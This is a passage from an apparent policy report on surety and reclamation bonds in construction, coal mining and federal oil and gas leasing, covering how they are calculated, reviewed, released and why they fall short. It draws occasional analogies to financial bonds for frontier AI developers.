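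Graphic brought in other firms to do much of the repair work. In April 2019 it declared RCM in default but said it was not yet terminating the contract, hoping that RCM or Arch would finish the job. That September it asked Arch for $3.175 million to cover its repair costs. Arch refused because Graphic had never terminated RCM, and then sued for a ruling that it owed nothing. Graphic replied that it couldn't terminate a company that had substantially completed its work.

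The trial court sided with Arch in 2021, and the appeals court agreed in June 2022, four years after the first complaint. By then Graphic was pursuing only the missing window warranty, which it valued at $2 million. Arbitrators had meanwhile awarded Graphic roughly $1.8 million against RCM, the principal, but Graphic had no claim on the bond.

The result looks harsh, but the courts reasoned that the surety had agreed to guarantee the work on the understanding that it could choose the remedy, and perhaps find a cheaper one. Graphic's repairs took that choice away, and Graphic then asked Arch to pay for them. However, an owner with water coming through the windows has good reasons to act at once. A bond that gives the guarantor time to choose a remedy is a poor fit for an emergency unless it also lets the obligee take urgent measures without losing its claim.

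Even an owner who follows every step may have to wait for the surety to act. The form requires the surety to respond "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of days. If the surety stalls, the owner can send a further notice, and seven days later the surety is in default. This only gives the owner the right to pursue its legal remedies, while the building remains unfinished. The Baldwin Group reports that sureties' spending on defending and containing claims has risen substantially as a share of premiums, because more claims now involve replacement contractors, long negotiations and lawsuits.

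### Guarantees that pay on demand

Outside the United States, owners often avoid these disputes by requiring a guarantee that pays on demand. The owner presents the documents the guarantee calls for, often just a written statement that the contractor has defaulted, and the bank pays without checking whether the statement is true. The contractor can try to get the money back later. An American-style surety bond is conditional, so the owner has to establish the default before the surety pays.

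The National Academies Press digest compares surety bonds with letters of credit, the usual on-demand instrument in American construction:

| | Conditional surety bond | On-demand letter of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 100% of the contract price | 5–10% of the contract price |
| What the guarantor examines | The contractor's finances, record and ability to do the job | Mainly the contractor's collateral |
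| Response to a claim | Investigates, then completes, pays or denies | Pays if the documents are in order |
| Who arranges completion | Often the surety | The owner |
| Usual cost | 0.5–2% of the contract price, for the whole job | About 1% of the guaranteed amount each year |

British owners usually ask for a performance bond of about 10 percent of the contract price. Many of these bonds are conditional, especially on domestic projects, so owners who accept the smaller percentage don't always get paid faster in return. On-demand guarantees are more common in international work, where an owner may not want to prove a default in a foreign court.

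For the county library, a 10 percent letter of credit would pay $1 million within days but leave the county $500,000 short. A full surety bond would cover the $1.5 million gap, but perhaps only after months of investigation or years of litigation. The letter of credit may be cheaper on projects shorter than five years. According to the digest, a $50 million letter on a $500 million project costs about $500,000 a year, compared with a total of $2.5 million for a surety bond at the lowest usual rate, so the two would cost the same over five years.

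An on-demand guarantee shifts the risk of an unfair claim to the contractor. In *Edward Owen Engineering v Barclays Bank* (1978), an English company had agreed to supply greenhouses to customers in Libya. The customers never provided the letter of credit meant to secure their payments, so the company pulled out. The customers then claimed on the company's performance guarantee, and the English Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay because it had no clear evidence of fraud. Contractors who fear such claims can raise their prices or decline to bid.

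The choice of instrument also affects how closely the guarantor examines the contractor. A surety with an unsecured indemnity agreement could lose millions if the contractor is incompetent, so it has a much stronger reason to investigate before signing than a bank with good collateral, which would lose little.

### Whether the screening is worth its price

Sureties pay out a small share of what they collect. In the first nine months of 2025, claims equaled 20.5 percent of premiums, down from 24.9 percent a year earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026). This share, the loss ratio, rose to 23.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is weak evidence because claims can take years to develop. These figures cover all surety bonds, including those for licenses and court cases.

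A surety that charges a premium of 1 percent of the contract price and has a loss ratio of 20 to 25 percent would lose only $2,000 to $2,500 for every $1 million of work it guarantees. Expenses, including screening, take about half of the premium, and much of the rest is profit. AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers* reports a net profit margin above 30 percent in every year from 2014 to 2024, better than any other major line of American commercial insurance.

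Kraft, Park and Gransberg (2014) found a similar pattern in highway construction. Fewer than 1 percent of contractors defaulted, while performance bonds added an average of 1.5 percent to project costs. They called it a paradox that owners would pay this much to guard against such a rare event. If a default costs an owner 30 percent of the contract price and happens 1 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.3 percent of the price. On those figures, the bond is worth buying only if it also prevents defaults or improves the work in other ways, or if the owner is unusually averse to risk.

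The surety industry says that it both vets contractors and finishes their jobs, and it has paid for research to support this. EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025), commissioned by the Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), found that finishing a project after a default cost 85 percent more if the project was unbonded. It also suggested that unbonded projects might default up to ten times as often, but EY assumed that ratio rather than measuring it. EY tested ratios of 2.5, 5 and 10, and cited a Canadian economic model as an example of the highest. Other results came from interviews and a September 2021 survey of 100 owners, according to SFAA (2023).

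A more basic problem, which EY acknowledges in a footnote, is that risky private projects have more trouble getting bonds. Bonded projects would therefore probably do better even if the bond itself changed nothing, and EY's analysis doesn't adjust for this. The Canadian model has a similar gap. CANCEA's *The Economic Value of Surety Bonding in Canada* drew on more than 150,000 bonded projects, which provide little direct evidence of how often unbonded ones fail. The Surety Association of Canada commissioned CANCEA's later report, *Surety Bonding in Canada* (2025), although CANCEA says that it alone determined the study's design and contents.

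Better evidence comes from the 2010 change in the federal threshold, which freed contracts worth between $100,000 and $150,000 from the bond requirement. *Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) used this change to study federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. It estimated that bonding improved performance by 10.5 percent on delays and 3.7 percent on extra costs. After subtracting premiums, it estimated savings of about 4 percent of the federal construction budget. It also found suggestive evidence that sureties achieved this by selecting better contractors and by monitoring them.

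Their 2018 working paper notes that on the day the bond threshold rose, the government also relaxed its own paperwork and checks for contracts of this size. In construction, where both changes applied, the combined effect was close to zero, with slightly worse delays and slightly better costs. To isolate the effect of the bond, the researchers looked at other services, such as maintenance, that had never needed bonds. Those contracts improved when the paperwork and checks were relaxed. If construction would have improved as much from that change alone, losing the bond must have canceled the gain.

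That inference is reasonable, but it depends on less paperwork helping builders about as much as it helped other firms. The contracts were also small, and the study measured delays and overruns, which are far more common than default. The study is good evidence that a surety's screening improves ordinary performance, but it can't show how much a bond helps when a contractor on a large project goes bankrupt.

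### What the arrangement depends on

A surety can judge whether a contractor will keep its promise because drawings and specifications describe the promised work in detail. Sureties are more reluctant to issue bonds when that detail is missing. In a design-build project, one company both designs and constructs the building, so it has to find a bond before the detailed drawings exist. The National Academies Press digest warns transit agencies that such a contractor may be unable to get a bond for the full value of the work. If a contractor defaults, a new firm also relies on the specifications to bid on the remaining work.

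The price has to be known too. It sets the penal sum, and the unpaid part covers much of the cost of finishing the job. In the library example, the county's remaining $4 million paid for most of the work and the surety added $1.5 million. If the county had paid everything in advance, the same default would have cost the surety $5.5 million.

Most of the surety's options also require another firm that can do the job. Many contractors can finish a library, but if only one company had the skills a project needed, the surety could not take over the work or tender a replacement. It would have to finance the company that had just failed or pay the owner. Even where replacements exist, they may be scarce. Baldwin reports that the rush to build data centers is stretching electrical and mechanical subcontractors, some of which are taking on packages 20 to 50 percent larger than any they have handled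 before.

Finally, an inspector has to be able to tell whether the contractor has done the work properly, which is much easier for a window installation than for a promise to test an AI model thoroughly. In the Charlestown case, the two sides spent two and a half years in court over whether the bond applied, even though the windows leaked, their manufacturer identified faults in the installation, and both sides agreed on the important facts.

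## How a mine's reclamation bond is set, reviewed and released

The price of a building contract sets the size of its bond, but a new mine has no such price. The regulator has to estimate the cost of filling a pit that the operator has not dug yet, and revise the estimate as the mine changes. Later it has to decide when the land is in good enough condition to release the bond.

### From the reclamation plan to the permit

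Suppose a company wants to open a surface coal mine on 200 acres of pasture. Under SMCRA, the 1977 federal mining law, the company must apply for a permit and submit a reclamation plan. The plan describes where the company will dig and in what order, where it will store topsoil and broken rock, how it will reshape the land, what it will plant, and how people will use the land afterward.

The regulator is usually a state agency. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Overview of Federal Coal Program* (2025), 24 states run their own programs. The federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) regulates mines elsewhere and oversees the state programs.

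OSMRE's *Handbook for Calculation of Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2020) explains how the federal office calculates a bond amount from a reclamation plan. States can use this method or another one, as long as the bond would pay for the whole plan. OSMRE looks at the company's cost estimate but makes a separate one, which is sensible because a low estimate saves the company money.

The company must post the bond before the regulator issues the permit, and the minimum is $10,000. The company can divide the 200 acres into sections and bond only the one it is about to mine, as long as it bonds each further section before disturbing it. This lowers its premiums in the early years.

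### Pricing the worst moment

OSMRE sets the bond at the cost of reclaiming the mine if the company abandoned it when reclamation would be most expensive. That is often when the company has reached the lowest coal seam and has removed and piled up most of the rock that covered it, but has put little of the rock back. The estimator may have to compare several stages of the mining plan, because a long, shallow pit can cost less to fill than a short, deep one.

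Several other assumptions push the estimate up. OSMRE assumes that an outside contractor will do the work and that none of the mine's own machines will be available. It gives no credit for the scrap value of buildings or equipment, because nobody can predict what will be left on the site. It also assumes that the pit will have flooded in the time forfeiture takes.

OSMRE assumes that the company has followed its plan up to the day it leaves and that the mine has caused no unexpected water pollution. Both assumptions lower the estimate, so the bond may be too small if either is wrong.

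Moving earth is the largest cost. In the 200-acre example, suppose reclamation would cost the most when 100 acres need reclaiming and the pit needs 4 million cubic yards of loose rock. A large bulldozer could push 960 cubic yards an hour if it never stopped. In average conditions OSMRE assumes 50 minutes of work per hour, so the estimator uses 800 cubic yards an hour. The job therefore takes 5,000 machine-hours and costs $2 million at $400 an hour for the machine, its fuel and its driver.

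The table below illustrates the calculation for the whole mine. The rates for inflation, management, overhead and profit come from OSMRE's handbook, and the inflation rate is the handbook's worked example for 2013 to 2018. The per-acre rates for topsoil and planting come from the Arkansas Department of Environmental Quality's *Open Cut Bond Determination Form*. The other figures are assumptions.

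| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filling and grading the pit | 5,000 machine-hours at $400 | $2,000,000 |
| Demolishing buildings and removing roads | Assumed | $200,000 |
| Pumping out the flooded pit | Assumed | $50,000 |
| Spreading topsoil | 100 acres at $1,300 | $130,000 |
| Planting | 100 acres at $1,450 | $145,000 |
| Replanting where the first attempt fails | 20 acres at $1,450 | $29,000 |
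| **Direct costs** | | **$2,554,000** |
| Inflation over a five-year permit | 10.79% | $276,000 |
| **Direct costs after inflation** | | **$2,830,000** |
| Moving equipment to and from the site | 5%, assumed | $141,000 |
| Contingency for unexpected events | 5%, assumed | $141,000 |
| Redesigning the plan for the site as found | 5%, assumed | $141,000 |
| Hiring a firm to manage the project | 5% | $141,000 |
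| Contractor's overhead | 13% | $368,000 |
| Contractor's profit | 7% | $198,000 |
| **Bond** | | **$3,960,000** |

The percentages leave more room for judgment than machine-hours and acres, which are fairly easy to check. In a public comment to Idaho's regulators about bonds for metal and other hardrock mines, Walkins (2019) compared several sets of guidelines and found contingency allowances from 4 to 50 percent. A 50 percent allowance would raise the bond in the example to $5.23 million for the same mine.

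Basing the bond on an outside contractor's costs also gives a solvent company a reason to reclaim the land itself rather than forfeit the bond. At today's prices, the direct work costs the company about $2.55 million, or less if it uses machines it already has on site. If it leaves the job to the regulator, the surety bills it about $3.6 million.

### Keeping the amount up to date

SMCRA requires the regulator to adjust the bond when the mine's area or the expected cost of reclamation changes. A permit usually lasts five years. Federal officials and most of the state officials interviewed for GAO's 2018 report said they reviewed bonds at least every two and a half years, and when a change to the mining plan might affect the cost. Wyoming reviewed its bonds every year. Pennsylvania reviewed its bonds when the permit came up for renewal after five years, and could choose to review them at the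 midpoint.

When a mining company changes its permit, the regulator reviews its bond and must increase it if the change makes reclamation more expensive. An AI developer can rewrite the commitments in its safety framework without anyone recalculating how much money it should have at stake.

GAO's report describes three reviews with different outcomes. In one, OSMRE found that it needed another $5.7 million for a mine on Navajo land, partly for inflation and partly for costs, such as moving equipment to the site, that the operator had mistakenly left out of its estimate. OSMRE had missed the omission when it first set the bond, despite the separate federal estimate. It caught the error in the later review while the operator could still pay for it, and the operator provided the money.

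Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million in 2017 because fuel had become much cheaper and the mine could share the cost of reclamation equipment with a neighboring mine. Lowering bonds keeps operators from paying for risks that have gone away. But fuel prices can rise again, and the neighboring mine can close. The state would then have to raise the bond, possibly when coal companies were short of money.

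Utah reviewed the bond for one small mine too late to get it increased. The operator stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 the state recalculated the cost of reclamation and asked for about $195,000 on top of the $445,000 bond it already held. The operator never provided the increase, and the state had no practical way to make a bankrupt company do so. In 2017 the state collected the original bond, which an official told GAO would probably be enough after all, so the public may not have lost anything. OSMRE officials said it is also difficult to get larger bonds from operators that are struggling but not bankrupt, since a demand for more money may push them out of business.

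An operator facing a bigger bond could instead remove undisturbed land from the permit or adopt a more limited mining plan. The regulator may lower the bond if either change reduces the maximum reclamation cost it might face.

Inspections can reveal problems that a paperwork review would miss. The regulator must average one complete inspection per quarter and one partial inspection per month at each active mine. OSMRE also inspects a sample of mines in states that run their own programs. It made 1,388 of these inspections in the year to June 2016, against a target of 1,225.

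At a Tennessee mine, OSMRE inspectors found that the operator had left part of the regraded land too steep. OSMRE calculated that correcting the slope required another $272,000 of bond. In Pennsylvania, OSMRE found that a mine's water treatment system had no bond at all, and the state ordered the operator to post one within seven days. OSMRE could identify both problems by visiting the site or checking the files.

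If the operator abandons the mine, the regulator can let the surety arrange the reclamation instead of collecting the bond, much as a construction surety can arrange for a project to be finished. The operator still owes any cost that the bond doesn't cover.

### Getting the bond back

The company can recover its bond in three phases and has to apply for each release. After each application, the regulator inspects the land, looks for water pollution and recalculates the cost of the remaining work.

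Phase I covers filling the pit, regrading the land and controlling drainage. Once the company finishes this work, the regulator may release up to 60 percent of the bond but must keep enough to complete the reclamation. In the example, releasing the full 60 percent would return $2.38 million and leave $1.58 million. Spreading the topsoil and planting would cost about $470,000 with the same allowances for inflation and indirect costs, so the cap would leave a margin for error, with the regulator still holding more than three times what it expected to need.

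Phase II begins once plants are established. The regulator can release more money if runoff is not carrying too much sediment into streams, but it must keep enough to pay an outside contractor to replant, which is about $225,000 in the example. On prime farmland, the company must show that crop yields match those on unmined land, which in practice combines Phase II with Phase III.

For Phase III, the company has to show that the vegetation has lasted through the waiting period, which is five years where more than 26 inches of rain fall annually and ten years elsewhere. States decide what the company may plant. In West Virginia, land that will become forest needs at least 500 woody plants per acre, including five species of tree, three of them valuable hardwoods such as oak or maple. Once the wait is over and the company has met every other requirement, the regulator can release the rest of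 the bond. If polluted water still needs treatment, the regulator has to keep enough money to pay for it, either in the bond or in a separate arrangement such as a trust fund.

The waiting period exists because a slope that is green after one wet spring can be bare two years later. A single inspection on the day the company finished would not detect this.

OSMRE doesn't let a company avoid these steps by calling a release an adjustment. A company that has filled its pit has less work left, but to have its bond reduced for that reason, it must apply for a Phase I release, which includes an inspection.

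### Mines that stop producing and stay unreclaimed

A company that has stopped mining may have little reason to apply for release of its bond. SMCRA requires "contemporaneous" reclamation, meaning that the company must reclaim land as mining progresses. Savage (2022) testified to a House committee that the term is poorly defined and that regulators give companies a lot of room to leave mines idle.

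Idling can be profitable even for a healthy company, because the unspent money can earn more than the premium costs. At a 2 percent premium and an 8 percent return, the company in the example would gain about $70,000 a year by waiting, even though the cost of the work rises about 2 percent a year. After a Phase II release, the premium on the last $225,000 would be about $4,500 a year, so the bond would give the company even less incentive to finish.

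Some companies may be unable to finish reclamation without mining more because, as Savage pointed out, further mining often supplies both the money for it and the rock to fill old pits. As the industry shrinks, the last mines may have too little of either. A bond should cover the shortfall if it is large enough and the regulator is willing to declare a default. But the regulator may prefer to wait while a company keeps its permit and promises to reopen the mine.

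Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee asked GAO to find out to what extent operators were using long idle periods to avoid reclamation. GAO published its findings in November 2026. It counted 5,247 coal permits in 25 states and on the lands of four tribes as of spring 2025, and 2,936 of them (56 percent) had no associated coal production since 2000, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Interior Says It's Boosting Coal Cleanup Grants. Its Own Numbers Say Otherwise* (2026).

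Not all of these permits represent neglected mines. About 35 percent of all permits covered sites where reclamation was under way, and some of those companies may only have been waiting for their vegetation period to end. SMCRA also applies to roads and other structures that serve mines, so some permits may cover sites that were never meant to produce coal. GAO counted hundreds of sites that have gone decades without production and that operators have not fully reclaimed. Ward (2026) reported in *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago* that these mines are spread across Appalachia and include thousands of unreclaimed acres.

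The number of permits is also a poor guide to the amount of land. GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* (2026) gives a breakdown by region:

| Region | Permits | Acres | Average acres per permit | Coal produced in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachia | 4,752 | 1,011,979 | 213 | 157 million tons |
| Mid-Continent | 367 | 604,501 | 1,647 | 84 million tons |
| West | 128 | 905,959 | 7,078 | 271 million tons |

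Appalachia has 91 percent of the permits but only 40 percent of the land, so a national share of permits mostly reflects small Appalachian operations. If one large Western mine failed, it could leave as much land to reclaim as dozens of these small operations.

GAO warned that the longer land stays unreclaimed, the more likely the operator is to delay further or go bankrupt before reclaiming it. The amount of money at risk is unknown, and OSMRE does not measure how long operators take to finish reclamation after production ends. ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that OSMRE is therefore "missing key information on mines that may be at risk."

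OSMRE's four main measures track sites where operators have finished work or asked for a bond release, according to Bureaucracy Times. They leave out idle mines whose operators never apply. They can also make slow progress look better than it is. In fiscal 2025, the area given final release beat OSMRE's target by about 11 percent, but OSMRE had lowered the target from 38,980 acres to 34,542. The National Mining Association's *Mine Reclamation 2025* (2025) puts that year's total at 38,259 acres, which would have missed the old target. In 1997 the total was 86,912 acres. Some of the decline may reflect less mining in earlier years, so it doesn't prove that regulators or companies have become slower.

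OSMRE also has fewer people to look into the problem. Its staff fell 35 percent, from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. GAO attributed this mainly to deferred resignations, a hiring freeze and a reorganization of the Interior Department, which oversees OSMRE. The department had not planned which skills it needed to keep, and by August 2026 it had not assessed what the smaller office could do.

State inspectors do most routine mine inspections, so the federal cuts don't leave mines uninspected. OSMRE met its own inspection targets in all but four states in the 2025 evaluation year, according to Bureaucracy Times. But that year ended in June 2025, almost a year before the latest staff count, and officials in several OSMRE offices expected their capacity to decline. OSMRE last did a national study in 2010, and officials said they probably couldn't do another.

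The states are short of money too. In its own analysis, OSMRE recommended $80.4 million in grants to state and tribal regulators for fiscal 2026, but they received $63.7 million. The gap was $16.7 million, up from $4.2 million in 2021. Some states also fund their regulators partly from fees on coal production, so they have less money for supervision as mines close, just when more operators are likely to leave land unreclaimed.

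OSMRE has given Congress little warning of this and has not issued its required annual report since 2020. GAO recommended that OSMRE resume the reports, start measuring the time since each mine last produced coal, and review states' proposed program changes faster. GAO also recommended that the Interior Department plan its staffing. The department told Bureaucracy Times that OSMRE was reviewing the recommendations, but did not say which it would carry out.

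## Why reclamation bonds often fall short of the cost

Coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds and other financial assurances between July 2007 and June 2016, according to regulators' figures in a 2018 GAO report. The money covered the required reclamation in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in about 22 percent. Regulators didn't yet know the outcome in the other 26 percent, because it can take years to determine what an abandoned site needs and then reclaim it. Among the cases with a known outcome, the money fell short in about three in ten.

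The true rate could be higher or lower. GAO's percentages leave out bond pools, the common funds that several states use to top up bonds deliberately set below the cost of reclamation. Most of the forfeitures happened in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which have many small mines whose operators may have little money. Kentucky and West Virginia both have pools, so the percentages may leave out a large share of the forfeitures. GAO also didn't ask how big the shortfalls were, so a bond that fell $10,000 short counts the same as one that fell $10 million short.

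The operator still owes the difference, but an operator that has forfeited its bond rarely has much left to collect. The regulator can sue, find public money, or leave the site partly unreclaimed. OSMRE also gives states some of the fines it collects from mine operators. States received about $2.8 million in total from 2012 to 2017, less than the cost of reclaiming the 200-acre mine in the last section's example.

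Officials told GAO that bonds can fall short when mining departs from the plan or causes unexpected water pollution. OSMRE's estimates assume that neither will happen. Other bonds fall short because of how the regulator calculated the amount, or because a legislature fixed it decades ago.

### Mistakes in the calculation

In 2010, OSMRE reviewed how 23 states calculated their coal bonds and checked a sample of permits in each. In 10 of the states, it found at least one permit where it couldn't tell whether the bond was adequate. Some reclamation plans lacked the information needed to estimate the cost, so the finding doesn't show that all 10 states held too little money. But if federal reviewers couldn't work out the cost from a plan, the state probably couldn't either.

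Pennsylvania erred by calculating some bonds without using the actual size of the excavated area. In the last section's example, filling a pit of 4 million cubic yards cost $2 million before inflation and overheads. If the estimator had assumed 3 million cubic yards, the bond would have been about $775,000 too low, even with every other figure correct.

OSMRE and Pennsylvania agreed on a plan to fix this in August 2014. By February 2017 the state had recalculated the bond for every mine and collected the extra money for all but two. It was still pursuing those two in October 2017, nearly seven years after the review.

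Kentucky had left some costs out of its bond calculations, including moving equipment to and from the site. It agreed to an action plan in February 2011, but in May 2012 OSMRE decided that the state's new method, though better, would still produce bonds that were too small. OSMRE then began proceedings to take over the bonding part of Kentucky's program. The state responded by raising its minimum bonds and requiring a review of each bond every two years. *Back in the Spotlight*, a legal review of developments under SMCRA in 2013, credits the federal proceedings with forcing the change.

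The threat to Kentucky's authority worked, but OSMRE could easily miss such an error in its routine reviews. Its standing instructions for each state's annual review tell staff to look at results, such as whether the state is getting land reclaimed, but don't tell them to check bond calculations. A low bond has no effect on those results until an operator fails, so it can go unnoticed for years. The 2010 review was a special exercise that OSMRE's acting director had requested the year before. Appalachian Voices, an environmental campaign group, argues that OSMRE gave states so much leeway that they adopted insecure forms of bonding and low estimates.

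### Water that needs treatment indefinitely

Mining can expose minerals that react with air and water to form acid, which drains into streams. This acid mine drainage can continue long after plants have grown back on the land, and someone has to keep treating the water.

Under SMCRA, a regulator may not approve a mine that it expects to cause long-term water pollution, so the initial bond includes no money for treating such pollution. If the mine does cause it, the regulator must demand a larger bond. By then the mine may be near the end of its life, and the operator may be unable to pay.

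Surety bonds are also an awkward way to guarantee water treatment. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state regulators, told GAO that they suit shorter, well-defined obligations where the surety can be fairly sure it will be released. Water treatment may have no end date, so a surety would have to guarantee the operator's solvency indefinitely in return for an annual premium.

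Some regulators have turned to trust funds, which can pay for treatment out of investment income. If a fund is to last forever, it needs

fund = annual cost ÷ annual return after inflation

If treatment costs $100,000 a year, rising with inflation, and the fund earns 3 percent above inflation, the fund needs about $3.3 million. The bond for reclaiming the land in the 200-acre example was $3.96 million, so one modest treatment plant would nearly double the liability. If the fund earns only 2 percent above inflation, it needs $5 million.

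Pennsylvania lets operators set up trusts of this kind, which foundations hold and the state monitors. OSMRE also allows them in Tennessee, where it regulates the mines itself. West Virginia runs treatment systems at forfeited mines through a statewide fund, financed mostly by a tax on coal. Marshall University (2006) studied West Virginia's bonding and recommended a trust, either for each site or for the whole state. It advised against requiring bonds for the full cost of treatment because the market for such bonds was largely untested.

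A trust can cover a cost that never ends, but someone has to fund it first. An operator that discovers acid drainage two years before its mine closes has only that long to raise $3.3 million for the trust. Trusts work best where regulators recognize the problem while the mine is still making money.

A regulator that licensed AI models could create the same gap. If it approved a model's release only after finding its safeguards adequate, it would have trouble justifying a large bond against their failure. To avoid this, it would need to set the bond on the assumption that its approval might be wrong.

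### Amounts fixed in law

Coal regulators try to estimate the cost of reclaiming each mine, but the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for oil and gas wells, has mostly relied on flat minimum bonds. Until 2024 an operator could cover all its wells on one lease with a $10,000 bond, all its wells in one state with $25,000, or all its wells in the country with $150,000. The government set these amounts in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted them for inflation.

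GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly below the 2008 average after adjusting for inflation. Reclaiming a well would cost about $20,000 in GAO's low-cost scenario and $145,000 in its high-cost one. GAO could match about half of the bonds to particular wells. Of the matched bonds, 84 percent were too small even in the low-cost scenario, and those bonds applied to 99.5 percent of the matched wells. Fewer than 1 percent of the matched bonds would have been enough in the high-cost scenario.

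Inflation explains only part of this. The minimums also did not rise with the number of wells an operator drilled. One bond in the data covered 6,654 wells, which would come to about $23 a well at the nationwide minimum. The table below divides each minimum by the average number of wells that a bond of that type covered in 2018.

| Bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Same minimum, adjusted for inflation to 2018 | Average number of wells | Adjusted minimum per well | 2024 minimum per well |
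|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $66,279 | 10 | $6,600 | $15,000 |
| One state | $25,000 | $197,782 | 49 | $4,000 | $10,200 |
| The whole country | $150,000 | $1,186,693 | 374 | $3,200 | No longer available |

Even if the government had indexed the minimums to inflation from the start, they would have fallen well below $20,000 for a typical operator. Wells have also become deeper, from an average of about 3,700 feet in 1950 to 6,000 feet in 2008. One BLM field office assumes that plugging costs $10 a foot. At that rate, the added depth alone would have raised the cost from about $37,000 to $60,000 a well.

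A flat bond also gives the operator no reason to plug a particular well. Drilling a fiftieth well doesn't increase the bond, and plugging it doesn't return any money. GAO suggested that operators would have more incentive to plug wells promptly if the bond grew with each new well and shrank with each plugged one.

BLM's rules let it raise a bond above the minimum when an operator looked risky, up to the full expected cost of reclamation plus any royalties and penalties owed. From 2013, its policy was to review every bond at least every five years. Yet in 2018, 82 percent of bonds were still at the minimum. The power to raise bonds made little difference when officials had to justify each increase and the operator could point to the minimum in the regulations.

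So far, few operators have left BLM to pay for reclamation. In April 2019, it listed 296 orphaned wells out of about 96,000 wells on federal land. Most operators were still producing, had plugged their wells or had sold them. But the number of orphaned wells had doubled since 2009, and the bonds would have covered little of the cost if many operators had failed. The bonds totaled $204 million in 2018, while reclaiming every well would have cost about $1.9 billion even at $20,000 each.

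### The 2024 increase and its proposed reversal

In April 2024, BLM raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. Despite this big increase, a typical bond at the new minimum would still not cover the low-cost scenario in the table. The Interior Department, to which BLM belongs, puts the cost of reclaiming a well at about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024). At that price, a $500,000 bond would pay to reclaim seven wells.

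Operators with existing bonds had until June 2026 to increase a statewide bond and until June 2027 to increase a lease bond. The Bureau of Land Management then moved to extend the statewide deadline by a year in *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline*. It wrote the extension as a rule that would take effect automatically unless it drew significant adverse comments.

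Two days after the original deadline for statewide bonds, the Bureau of Land Management proposed to undo the increase. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) would return the minimums to $10,000 and $25,000, and the Bureau also sought comment on bringing back nationwide bonds at $150,000. Operators that had already posted larger bonds could ask for a reduction. The comment period closed on August 24, 2026, and the Bureau had not published a final rule by early December.

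The agency concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to reclaim their wells, but argues that its reviews will catch risky operators. Since the 2018 figures, it has introduced a standard scoring system and strict deadlines for correcting inadequate bonds. An operator with more than half of its wells idle must now provide a bond for its full liability. The agency can also deny new leases to a company that refuses to increase its bond.

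These are improvements on the reviews that left 82 percent of bonds at the minimum, but the proposal still relies on officials to raise bonds one at a time, which the earlier system failed to do. If officials miss one review, a $25,000 minimum could leave dozens of wells almost unprotected, whereas a high minimum would ensure that the operator had still posted a substantial sum.

The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, counted 15,822 public comments on the proposal and found that 99.5 percent opposed it (Groetzinger, 2026, *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*). Comment totals mostly measure how well campaigns organize their supporters, so this is weak evidence of wider public opinion and doesn't show how large a bond should be.

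If a law on AI safety bonds set the bond at a fixed dollar amount, the bond could become inadequate much faster than the oil and gas minimums did. Inflation took decades to erode those minimums, but what a frontier developer could gain by breaking a commitment may grow with its revenue, which can multiply within a few years. A bond tied to the developer's revenue or training spending would track that gain more closely than one tied to a consumer price index.

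### Pools that collect too little

Six coal states had a bond pool or similar system in 2017: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia. In most of them, the operator posts a bond for less than the full cost of reclamation and pays into a common fund, usually through a fee on each ton of coal. If an operator fails, the state spends the operator's bond first and then draws on the fund. Maryland, however, requires a bond for the full estimated cost and keeps its pool as a backup.

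Pools make sense when failures are rare and unrelated. If one mine in a hundred fails each year, the other ninety-nine can cover the shortfall cheaply, and no mine has to tie up the full cost of its own reclamation. Federal rules require a pool to have enough money at all times to reclaim every site in default. They also require it to give operators a "substantial economic incentive" to reclaim their own sites, but don't define the phrase.

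West Virginia's pool, the Special Reclamation Fund, shows how hard the first requirement is to meet. State law caps the individual bond at $5,000 an acre. For the 200-acre mine in the earlier example, the bond would cover $1 million of the almost $4 million cost, and the fund would have to cover the other $2.96 million. West Virginia taxes coal at 27.9 cents a ton for reclamation, so it would have to tax 10.6 million tons to pay for this one mine. The state produced about 96 million tons in 2015. Taxing that much coal would raise $27 million a year, enough for nine such mines, but some of the tax has to pay for water treatment at mines that failed years ago.

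Marshall University compared the state's bonds with what past forfeitures had cost and found the bonds too low. Bonds for sites with acid drainage would have needed to be much higher still. According to *Back in the Spotlight*, the state later increased the tax after pressure from OSMRE and lawsuits by environmental groups.

A tax on production also brings in less money when claims on the fund rise, because falling demand for coal closes mines and bankrupts operators. The state can raise the tax on the surviving mines, but that makes it harder for the weakest to stay in business.

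The fund is also vulnerable to the failure of a single large company. In 2020 the mine operator ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money while holding more than 100 permits in West Virginia. The state's environmental regulator asked a court to put the company's mines under a receiver instead of taking the usual steps of revoking the permits and forfeiting the bonds. It warned that taking on all the sites at once could overwhelm the Special Reclamation Fund. Regulators have a reason to avoid declaring a default when the pool can't survive the failure of a large member.

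A pool for frontier AI developers would have this weakness from the start because it would have so few members. If five companies each paid in $100 million and one of them caused a $2 billion loss, the fund would cover a quarter of it. The other four might be unable to refill the fund if the same event had driven away their investors or led governments to restrict their models.

### Guarantors that fail

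A surety bond is worth only what the surety can pay. In Alabama, a surety that had guaranteed four mines for a total of $760,000 became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected $127,000, or about 17 percent. Alaska had collected nothing by August 2017 on a forfeited $150,000 bond from another failed surety.

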